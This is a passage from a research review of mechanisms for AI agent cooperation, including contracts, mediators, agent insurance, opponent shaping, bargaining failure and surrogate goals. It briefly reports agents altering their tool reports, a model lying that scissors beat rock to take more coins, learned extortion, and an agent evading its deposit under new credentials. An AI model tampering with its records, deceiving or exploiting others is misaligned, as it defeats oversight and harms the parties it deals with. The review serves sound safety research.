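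As with repetition, mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Ruth's agent expects Owen's to reject every contract, it gets 1 whether it accepts or not. If it expects Owen's agent to ignore the mediator and defect, it gets 1 whether it delegates or not. Both agents can therefore keep defecting, although neither would lose anything by accepting a contract or delegating. Haupt and colleagues avoid this by letting one agent propose the contract. If Ruth's agent makes the proposal, Owen's can't expect it to reject a contract it has just proposed.

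In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the players accepted the winning contract even more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% did. Because the players voted on proposals, one good proposal could make up for several bad ones. Mediation worked less well than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a mediator that would have benefited them.

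Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which all six models began with equal shares. A model's share then grew if it earned more than the others, much as users might switch to whichever agent gets them the best results. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that defected or failed to delegate lost share, and the average payoff rose to 0.99 or more.

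This is encouraging because it suggests that competition between developers could strengthen cooperation once a good mechanism is in place. But the simulation only changed how common each model was, and no model learned anything new. A developer that trained an agent specifically to exploit contracts might get a different result. Enforcement in the experiment was also free and perfect.

### Contracts in code and in words

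A real contract also has to cover events that unfold over time. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares. Stepping on a square costs a chip of the same colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. Players can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but can break those promises. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

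The researchers then let the players negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that listed which squares each player would pay for. Both players had to accept the code, and software made the payments. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

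Across six models and 80 boards, the players earned 77% of the best possible joint score with no contract, 89% with a contract written in code and 75% with one written in ordinary language. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with code and 46% with ordinary language.

The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, so its mistakes do not explain the poor results of ordinary-language contracts. The two kinds of contract were also about equally generous, each covering around 2.6 squares per game. The two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game under code contracts and 1.4 under ordinary-language contracts. In 74% of refusals under code and 94% under ordinary language, the player turning down the deal argued that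 the contract already provided what they needed.

Code therefore seems to help partly by making the gaps in an agreement visible. It would probably help less where events are hard to foresee, because a list of squares can't include one that nobody thought of. These results come from older models playing against copies of themselves, mostly with one game per board.

### Unfair terms and captured mediators

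On half of the boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. On these boards, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have done alone on only 6% of these boards, so the contracts were usually not a Pareto improvement over playing alone.

A third type of contract let players trade the points they would earn for finishing, and the stronger player used its position to its advantage. In 39% of these contracts (74% with the Qwen models), only one player received any points from the other. On boards where neither player had an advantage, the one that spoke first secured about 60% of the traded points. When GPT-4.1 played the stronger side, it negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if it could see how much the other player depended on it, compared with 5.1 if it couldn't.

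Tewolde and colleagues saw a similar imbalance between models. Under contracts, the two Gemini versions averaged 1.14 and 1.06 on a scale where full cooperation scores 1, which was possible only because other players paid them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game it earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected, although its results varied widely. The researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". When an agent signs a contract this unfavorable, enforcement protects the other side at the principal's expense.

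A different worry with a mediator is that somebody may control it. Suppose Owen has secretly bought the concierge, so that when both agents delegate, it books one table for Ruth and holds all the others for Owen. Ruth then gets 0. If her agent thinks this has happened with probability c, delegating is worth 2(1 − c) to her and staying out is worth 1, so the agent should delegate only if c is below one half.

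A less obvious abuse is to charge for the service. Each diner gains 1 from mediation, so a concierge with no competitors can charge each of them 0.9 and they will still delegate. The freedom to stay out protects them from ending up worse off, if they know the rule, but it doesn't guarantee them a share of the gain. Competing mediators would help, as would letting the agents vote on the design.

Neither mechanism protects outsiders. If the players are petrol stations again, the contract fines any station that undercuts the others, and the mediator is a pricing service that runs a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this use of their work. A court would normally refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a program that holds the stations' deposits could enforce it anyway.

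### Actions that are hard to verify

Owen's agent might hold its extra tables under other people's names. Suppose that an agent pays p whenever a verifier finds that it defected. The verifier catches a real defection with probability v and wrongly convicts a cooperator with probability f. Defecting gains 1 and adds (v − f)p to what the agent can expect to pay, so cooperation requires

(v − f)p > 1

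Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system that compensates users when an agent breaks one of its company's promises to them, such as never to email anyone outside an approved list. The company writes the promise as a program and puts down a deposit, held by a separate program on a blockchain. Software records the agent's actions. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim with a bond, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the claim is right, the user gets a fixed payout from the deposit, and if it is wrong, the company keeps the bond. The user also wins if the company fails to produce the record within three days. Contracts between agents could use the same system.

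In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. At these rates, the formula requires a payment above 1/(0.636 − 0.067) ≈ 1.76, so Ruth and Owen's payment of 2 would still be enough. When the researchers made the agents record permissions and important actions in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives to 7.4%, which lowers the minimum payment to 1.38. Developers can therefore reduce the payment a contract needs by improving what their agents record.

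The system handles only rules that a program can check, such as "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like". Many duties in human contracts, such as acting in good faith, are also hard for a program to check. Hua and colleagues also assume that the verifier is honest and that the agent can't tamper with the recording software. There is good reason to keep the agent away from the record, because METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts under review.

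Poor verification requires larger payments. If a verifier catches one defection in ten and never convicts an innocent agent, the payment must exceed 10, which is ten times what the defector gained and may be more than it has.

### Harm greater than the offender can pay

Suppose a lone cooperator loses 100 instead of getting 0, and each agent has only 2 to pay. The contract still removes the temptation to defect, since a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. But if Owen's agent defects by mistake with probability e, cooperating is worth 2(1 − e) + (2 − 100)e = 2 − 100e to Ruth, while defecting is worth 1 whatever Owen's agent does. Her agent should therefore cooperate only if e is below 1%. If Owen's agent could pay 102, Ruth would get 2 from cooperating either way, so her agent could cooperate at any error rate. A deposit can therefore be large enough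 to deter deliberate defection but far too small to protect the other side from a mistaken one.

Limited means also make agents and their owners careless. Suppose a company with assets of £2 million runs a laboratory agent that earns it £500,000 a year. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cause £100 million of damage. A safety check costing £300,000 a year would reduce that chance to 0.1%.

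| Per year | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company's earnings | £500,000 | £200,000 |
| Expected damage | £1,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected payment by the company | £20,000 | £2,000 |
| **Net gain to the company** | **£480,000** | **£198,000** |
| **Net gain to everyone together** | **−£500,000** | **£100,000** |

The check prevents £900,000 of expected damage for £300,000, but it saves the company only £18,000, because the company cannot lose more than its £2 million. The company therefore skips the check and runs a laboratory that does more harm than good. The legal economist Shavell (2005) analyses this as the problem of "judgment-proof" parties, whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such parties take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often.

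A larger deposit would change the company's choice. The check reduces the chance of an accident by 0.9 percentage points, so it pays for itself once the company has at least £300,000 / 0.009 ≈ £33 million to lose. A deposit of that size would be enough to make this company run the check, but it would cover only a third of the possible damage, leaving the victims of an accident £67 million short.

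Several proposals would put more money behind an agent's promises. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a standard for agents that handle a user's funds, under which the agent's provider posts collateral before receiving the money and the user can buy extra cover. An insurer that could pay the full £100 million would charge a laboratory about £900,000 a year less if it ran the check, which would give the laboratory a reason to do so.

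The payments in a contract work only if the agent protects its principal's money or the principal controls the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents don't value money by default, so a fine may not deter them, and that agents designed to value their own money could come into conflict with their principals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also warns that an agent without an identifiable owner might abandon its deposit and return as a copy with new credentials.

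Current arrangements cover very little. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms of 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a firm that pays £200 a month could recover £2,400 if an agent destroyed a database worth £500,000. A deposit like the one in Hua and colleagues' own system can also run out, because one fault in a widely used agent could easily produce a thousand claims in a day. In their example, a deposit of 1 ETH (a unit of cryptocurrency) covers ten claims of 0.1 ETH each, and further claims wait until the company adds money.

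*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a financial reserve makes sense only for losses that can be measured in money and compensated. For irreversible harm, it proposes making the catastrophic action "structurally impossible" in advance. This is convincing as far as compensation goes, since no payment can undo the release of a pathogen. A deposit is still useful, because the company in the example decides whether to buy the safety check before anything has gone wrong, and having £33 million of its own money at stake would affect that decision. But even with the check, the laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an accident every year, and a deposit can't reduce that remaining risk.

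## Training agents to cooperate

Contracts and deposits change what an agent stands to lose. A developer can also train the agent to cooperate, usually with reinforcement learning. But if Ruth's and Owen's agents both learn through reinforcement learning, and each gets its own principal's payoff as its reward, they will probably learn to defect.

### Why each agent learns to defect

At a single dinner, defecting gives an agent's principal one more point than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. An agent that learns from its own principal's payoff therefore cooperates less and less, and each principal ends up with 1 point.

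Meeting every Friday could change this, because Ruth's agent can then reward cooperation. Let a be the probability that it cooperates after Owen's agent has cooperated, and b the probability that it cooperates after Owen's agent has defected. Cooperating tonight costs Owen 1 and raises the chance that Ruth's agent cooperates next Friday by a − b. Her agent's cooperation is worth 2 to him, so his agent gains by cooperating if

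2δ(a − b) > 1

At δ = 0.8, a has to exceed b by more than 0.625. Tit-for-tat, with a = 1 and b = 0, easily meets this condition. A new agent whose a and b are more or less random usually doesn't, so Owen's agent learns to defect whatever Ruth's agent does. Cooperating then only reduces Ruth's payoff, so her agent lowers both a and b towards zero.

Each agent mistakenly treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, when the other is learning from it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls such agents naive learners. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round on the dinner table's scale, almost exactly what they would get if both always defected.

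Language models often start out more cooperative than this, but the same training makes them less so. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three games. In one of them, two players divide ten coins per round. Each draws a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They send each other one message and then state how many coins they want. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all the coins, they get five each and average (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. The trained models told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins, so they ended up at the lower average.

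### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means acting so as to influence how another learning agent will come to behave. Foerster and colleagues introduced an early form of it, called LOLA after the title of their paper. Let θ_R and θ_O be the numbers that define Ruth's and Owen's agents' strategies, and let V_R be Ruth's expected payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ_R to raise V_R(θ_R, θ_O). A LOLA agent first predicts the change Δθ_O that Owen's agent will make when it next learns, and raises this instead:

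V_R(θ_R, θ_O + Δθ_O) ≈ V_R(θ_R, θ_O) + Δθ_O · ∂V_R/∂θ_O

The last term is how far Owen's agent will move, multiplied by how much Ruth gains from the move. Owen's agent moves towards cooperation when 2δ(a − b) exceeds 1, so a LOLA agent has a reason to widen the gap between a and b, which brings it closer to tit-for-tat. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of 1.94 per round and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners.

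LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits. Its method, M-FOS, treats a whole game as a single move in a longer game and learns which actions earn the most reward over 100 of the partner's learning steps, without needing a model of how the partner learns.

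Looking further ahead made the agents better at extortion, which here means making it worthwhile for the other agent to cooperate while taking most of the gain. Suppose Ruth's agent cooperates seven times in ten after Owen's agent has cooperated, and never after Owen's agent has defected. If Owen's agent always cooperates, Owen gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 per round and Ruth gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. If Owen's agent always defects, both get 1. Cooperating therefore earns Owen an extra 0.4 per round and Ruth an extra 1.3.

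On the same scale, an M-FOS agent earned 2.49 against a naive learner, which earned 0.86. The naive learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but it learned in small steps and never caught up. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. Two M-FOS agents earned 1.99 each when playing each other. Lu and colleagues got this result by training the agents against naive learners first, then gradually shifting them to training against each other.

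### Cooperation from mutual extortion

These methods need special machinery to predict or track how a partner learns. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026), from a Google team, showed that fairly ordinary training can do without it if the partners are varied enough. The team trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

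Weis and colleagues tried a standard learning algorithm and a new one, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it moves. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Their explanation for this cooperation builds on *Multiagent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and the team tested the explanation one step at a time.

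They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its network did not change during the game.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. An agent that always adapts is open to extortion, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. The new agent learned to extort. With the standard algorithm, it earned about 2.25 per round on the dinner table's scale, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation.

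Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. The earlier example suggests why this leads to cooperation. Suppose a partner cooperates seven times in ten after an agent cooperates and never after it defects. At δ = 0.8, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and can expect to gain 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12 in return. Each agent's attempt at extortion therefore makes cooperation worthwhile for the other. Cooperation rose first within games and then across training, although neither agent got any reward for fairness.

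Two further experiments each removed one condition, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents never met the fixed strategies, so they had no reason to become adaptable. In the other, they met the same mixture of partners but knew from the start which kind they faced. An agent that already knows it is playing another learner can defect whatever its partner does during the game. The second result shows that varied partners aren't enough, because the agents also have to rely on their partner's behaviour to decide how to act.

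The label in the experiment showed only the type of a learning partner, not its past behavior. A good record might well preserve cooperation even though the label destroyed it, so this result may not conflict with reputation systems, which depend on knowing who one's partner is.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could also learn to cooperate this way, since they already adapt to what they read and train on varied tasks. That may be too hopeful, because Piche and colleagues' language models could adapt as well, yet still became greedy when trained against copies of themselves. Adding older copies as partners didn't help, perhaps because they were too similar. A pool of very different partners might work better.

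The result may also depend on the networks being weak. Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and a known last round gives agents that can keep track of the rounds a reason to defect throughout. Weis and colleagues note that their small networks in effect treated the game as endless. Gemini 3 Pro might not treat it that way, since it stopped cooperating in the final round of Affonso's games. Even the small networks did not always keep cooperating. Some pairs of extortioners trained with the standard algorithm fell back into defection.

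### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and its successors to a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The shaper and its partner play five games of 20 rounds each. The partner learns after each game, while the shaper learns only after all five. The shaper can also see a running count of past outcomes, so it can find out how its moves change the partner over time.

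In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Two ordinary learners ended with 1.00 each. A shaper got 3.96 and its partner 0.10, so the shaper defected almost every time while its partner kept cooperating. Giving an ordinary learner a running count of the current game's outcomes didn't have this effect.

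The same method also helped both agents when their interests were closer. In a Stag Hunt, ordinary learners mostly settled for the smaller prey and averaged 1.30 each. When one of the pair was a shaper, each earned 3.96, close to the maximum of 4. The method also produced mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but only after the researchers raised the shaper's reward for it from 3 to 6. Whether the partner benefits therefore depends on the shaper's reward.

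This is a risk for a company that keeps retraining its negotiating agent on past deals, because a regular trading partner could gradually teach the agent to accept bad terms. Freezing the agent prevents that attack but leaves it open to others. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times as large, set to low reasoning effort. In the coin game, the smaller model learned to take more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with it.

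### Rewarding the group, or good conduct

An obvious alternative is to reward each agent for the total that both players earn. Piche and colleagues compared this with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping cheap enough for language models. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to its advantage, A₁, which is how much better than expected it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment reinforces it according to

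A₁ + βγ · A₂ · (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

Here A₂ is the move's advantage for the partner, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts the future. The extra term favours moves that help the partner if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if they have gone badly. The result resembles tit-for-tat, but it also works in games where nobody has labelled the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

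The table shows average points per round in the coin game.

| Training | With an agent trained the same way | With a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained to maximize the group's total reward cooperated nearly perfectly with others trained the same way, but greedy agents exploited them badly. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from cooperation but were harder to exploit. A new agent trained specifically against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

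The method has several weaknesses. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and repeating the training on another model, Olmo 3, produced garbled output. The developer also needs to know the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. The trained agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

Other researchers train models on moral objectives and hope that the lesson carries over to new situations. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with an extra reward for either moral choices or moral reasoning, then tested them on 30 short stories about matters such as corruption and loyalty. For the largest model, a score for unethical choices fell from 0.048 to 0.035 with rewards for choices and 0.032 with rewards for reasoning.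 But its accuracy on 200 questions about right and wrong also fell, from 78% to 66.5%. A smaller version of the same model made slightly worse choices in the stories and answered the questions slightly better. Training the largest model on the game's payoffs alone changed very little, so the moral rewards do seem to have had an effect, though an unpredictable one.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate prepared examples. This gives the developer more direct control over what the model learns, but the model may still behave wrongly in situations unlike the examples.

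There is reasonable evidence that trained cooperation can carry over to new partners, but much less that it carries over to new games. Piche and colleagues, for example, trained separate agents for each game. An agent that has learned to share coins fairly may still hold more restaurant reservations than it needs.

### Competition and exploitation

A cooperative agent also has to survive in the market. Hammond and colleagues point out that users adopt some agents and discard others, and recommend testing whether an agent's traits persist under this pressure. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a related problem in an economic model of people who cooperate only under certain conditions. Moral AI makes cooperation credible, so these people cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. This creates selection pressure against them, which gradually reduces demand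 for moral AI.

The coin game suggests that the danger is much greater for unconditional cooperators than for reciprocal ones. Suppose agents meet at random, and a share x of them use Advantage Alignment while the rest are greedy. Advantage Alignment agents average 41.6x + 26.2(1 − x) and greedy agents average 30.0x + 27.5(1 − x), so Advantage Alignment earns more once x exceeds about 10%. Agents trained on the total reward earn less than greedy ones whatever their share of the population, because greedy agents do better against both kinds of partner. Results vary a lot between training runs, so the 10% is only a rough guide, but it does mean that reciprocal agents can earn more than greedy ones before everyone else becomes cooperative.

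The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes the broader objection that, in an open market, nobody can assume that every agent has had the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to give up one's own payoff will still hold under stronger optimisation. The foundation therefore prefers to redesign the interaction, for instance with contracts. The two approaches are compatible, and a reciprocal agent is probably a safer party to a contract than a greedy one looking for loopholes.

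Exploitation by a new kind of partner is harder to rule out. Foerster and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated version of LOLA could exploit the original, and found that it gained nothing. But five years later, M-FOS earned 2.27 against LOLA's 0.91. Training against an opponent that learns helps. In simulated groups of six, *Learning to Contest* (2026) measured the advantage of a free rider that had learned the best way to exploit the others, on a scale where 1 means no advantage. The advantage was between 1.8 and 2.2 when the cooperators had trained against a fixed free rider. It was between about 1.2 and 1.5 when they had trained against one that adapted, so the free rider still came out ahead.

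### Rare disasters

Training usually maximises average reward, and a good average can hide a rare catastrophe. Lu and colleagues also had their agents play Chicken, where both drivers get 0 if they both swerve, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get −100 if they crash. LOLA agents learned to drive straight, because this forces most learning partners to swerve. They averaged 0.94 against naive learners but −85.96 against each other.

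If a share f of a LOLA agent's partners are also LOLA agents and the rest are naive learners, its average is 0.94(1 − f) − 85.96f, which is positive when f is below about 1.1%. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore prefer this agent to one that always swerves, even if one meeting in a hundred went disastrously wrong.

Training can fix this particular failure. Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in the same game, so they hardly ever crashed, and any developer can test an agent against its own copies. But the developer has to know which partners to include in training. Piche and colleagues, who tested their agents against greedy and learning partners, offer no guarantee about the worst case. Testing against more partners would help, though no practical number of tests can establish a very low failure rate. If a crash would be irreversible, the developer needs a safeguard that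 still works when training fails.

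## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Repeated play, contracts and training are all meant to help agents reach an agreement, but none of them works every time. Some researchers therefore look for ways to reduce the harm from bargaining failures, which are damaging breakdowns, such as a carried-out threat, that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have an AI agent negotiate over a territory worth 10. Each country would win a fight half the time, and fighting would cost each 4, whoever won. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to each country. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 5 to each, because neither has to fight. Even if both agents know this, their countries may still end up fighting.

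### Why rational agents still fight

Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Suppose there is one chance in four that Southland has secret weapons, with which it would win nine times in ten. If it has them, a fight is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to Southland and 1 − 4 = −3 to Northland. Northland's agent makes a single final offer, and Southland accepts anything at least as good as a fight. If Northland offers 5, Southland accepts with or without the weapons, and Northland keeps 5. If Northland offers 1, Southland accepts only if it has no weapons, so Northland can expect 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × (−3) = 6. Northland therefore does better on average with the low offer, which leads to a fight one time in four. Southland could say it has the weapons, but it would gain from saying so even if it had none, so Northland has little reason to believe it.

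Agents can also commit to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either learns what the other has done.

Suppose each agent in the territory dispute can either insist on 6 or be willing to settle for 4. If both are willing to settle, they split the territory equally and get 5 each. If both insist, their countries fight and get 1 each. An agent that thinks the other will settle with probability q can expect 6q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 5q from insisting and 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q from settling, so insisting is better when q is above 3/4. Two agents that are each 80% sure the other will settle will therefore both insist, and their countries will fight.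 An agent could promise to back down if it discovers a clash, but that would give the other agent even more reason to insist.

Different ideas of fairness can have the same effect. Northland may think each country should get half, while Southland, with three times the population, thinks it should get 7.5. These shares add up to 12.5, but there are only 10 to divide. Both countries have a reason to refuse what they consider unfair, because a country known to accept anything above 1 will soon be offered little more than 1. Game theorists have devised several formulas for a fair split, and the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even advanced AI systems might not agree on one.

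### Replacing the fight with a lottery

Suppose talks fail one time in five and an agreement is worth 5 to each country on average. Each country can then expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If the countries agree in advance to hold a lottery whenever talks fail, each can expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. They don't have to agree on a fair split or on whose fault the failure was.

When one country is stronger, the lottery can give it the same chance of winning as a war would. If nobody knows those chances, the countries could instead honour the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

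Each country can count on this gain only if both agents keep bargaining as if failure still meant a fight. Suppose Northland's agent raises its demand to 8 because failure is now worth 5. Southland's agent still bargains as if refusing meant a fight, so it gives in half the time, because accepting would leave Southland with 2 and a fight would leave it with 1. Southland can then expect 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, which is less than the 4.2 it could expect when failure meant war. If Southland foresees this, it will refuse to take part in the lottery.

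If both agents make tougher demands, all talks may fail and every dispute may go to the lottery. Each country still gets 5 on average if the losers always hand over the territory. If a share d of lotteries end in a fight, each country gets 5 − 4d, which is less than the 4.2 it would get without the lottery once d exceeds one in five. If the agents bargain as before, only a fifth of disputes reach the lottery. Each country then gets 5 − 0.8d, which is above 4.2 unless every lottery ends in a fight.

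### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a way to keep the bargaining unchanged. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played.

In the example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or yield it. A country with an army always beats one without, so by default both send armies. The new instructions forbid armies and tell each agent to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table shows what the countries themselves get.

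| What the agents do | Default instructions (armies) | New instructions (no armies) |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents still count a clash as −3, so their choice is unchanged and they should demand the desert just as often. Their countries are no worse off in any row, and in the first they avoid the war. Each country's new instructions apply only if the other country has given its agent the same ones, because otherwise a country that raised no army could lose everything to one that did.

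The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Few game theorists would object to the first, but the second is doubtful for language models. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, changing only the wording made one model in five much less generous. If an agent is bolder when the dispute is about leaders than when it is about armies, its country may get 1 instead of 2.

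In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that the countries may not be able to agree on a fixed division beforehand, because they may disagree about what would happen without a deal. If Northland and Southland each expect their own agent to win 6 of the 10, no division looks like an improvement to both. They can agree on a safe Pareto improvement without settling that disagreement, because it makes them better off under either forecast.

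### Selling the savings

The new instructions in the desert example work only if each country can verify that the other's agent treats a harmless clash as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what happens. In what they call a token game, each side writes a move on a piece of paper, and the sides must then do what they agreed beforehand for that combination of moves. A court could enforce such an agreement without looking inside anyone's agent.

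Their later paper adds an outside buyer, which fits the territory dispute well. If both agents insist, the countries hold the lottery instead of fighting, and each then pays 4 to the buyer. This leaves each country with 5 − 4 = 1 on average, the same as after a fight, so the agents have as much reason to compromise as before. The buyer pays the countries in advance for the right to this money. If it expects talks to fail one time in five, that right is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so each country receives 0.8 at the start. Each country's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 5, as it did with the simple lottery, but neither agent gains by hardening its demands.

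The scheme has three awkward requirements. The buyer profits when talks fail, so it must have no way to influence them. The agents shouldn't learn the price until they have made their moves, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. The countries also have to be able to pay, but a payment that stands in for a catastrophic war would be larger than anyone could afford, just as the laboratory's deposit could not cover the worst accident.

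Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler schemes without a buyer on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games offered safe Pareto improvements much more often when the players could also commit to paying each other. These tests help compare the schemes, but they don't show how often any of them would help in practice, because real disputes aren't randomly generated.

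### Surrogate goals

If only one side is willing to change its agent, it can give the agent a surrogate goal, which is an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named it. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if the blackmailer follows through.

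The bakery's agent threatened to block the loading bay before Mother's Day unless the florist paid £250. Blocking the bay would cost the florist £300, and the bakery would be fined £60. Suppose the florist tells its agent to treat the bakery burning £60 of its own money as just as bad as a blocked bay. The bakery's agent can then threaten to burn £60 instead. If the florist's agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, the results per threat are as follows.

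| | Threat to block the bay | Threat to burn £60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Florist's expected loss** | 0.8 × £250 + 0.2 × £300 = £260 | 0.8 × £250 = £200 |
| **Bakery's expected gain** | 0.8 × £250 − 0.2 × £60 = £188 | 0.8 × £250 − 0.2 × £60 = £188 |

The bakery has no reason to object, because it gains as much as before. The florist still pays 80% of the time, so a surrogate goal removes the harm of a carried-out threat but doesn't prevent extortion. The florist might do better by ordering its agent never to pay, but the bakery would block the bay if it didn't believe the order or wanted to make an example of the florist.

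### Testing surrogate goals in language models

The florist's agent has to give in to a threat that wouldn't hurt the florist exactly as often as it would give in to a real one. In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which reports what they believe is the first experiment on whether language models can do this.

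They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. It threatens either to spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn that money. The researchers compared four methods:

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
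- Fine-tuning trains the model on examples in which it answers surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method uses separate conversations. The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the matching ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

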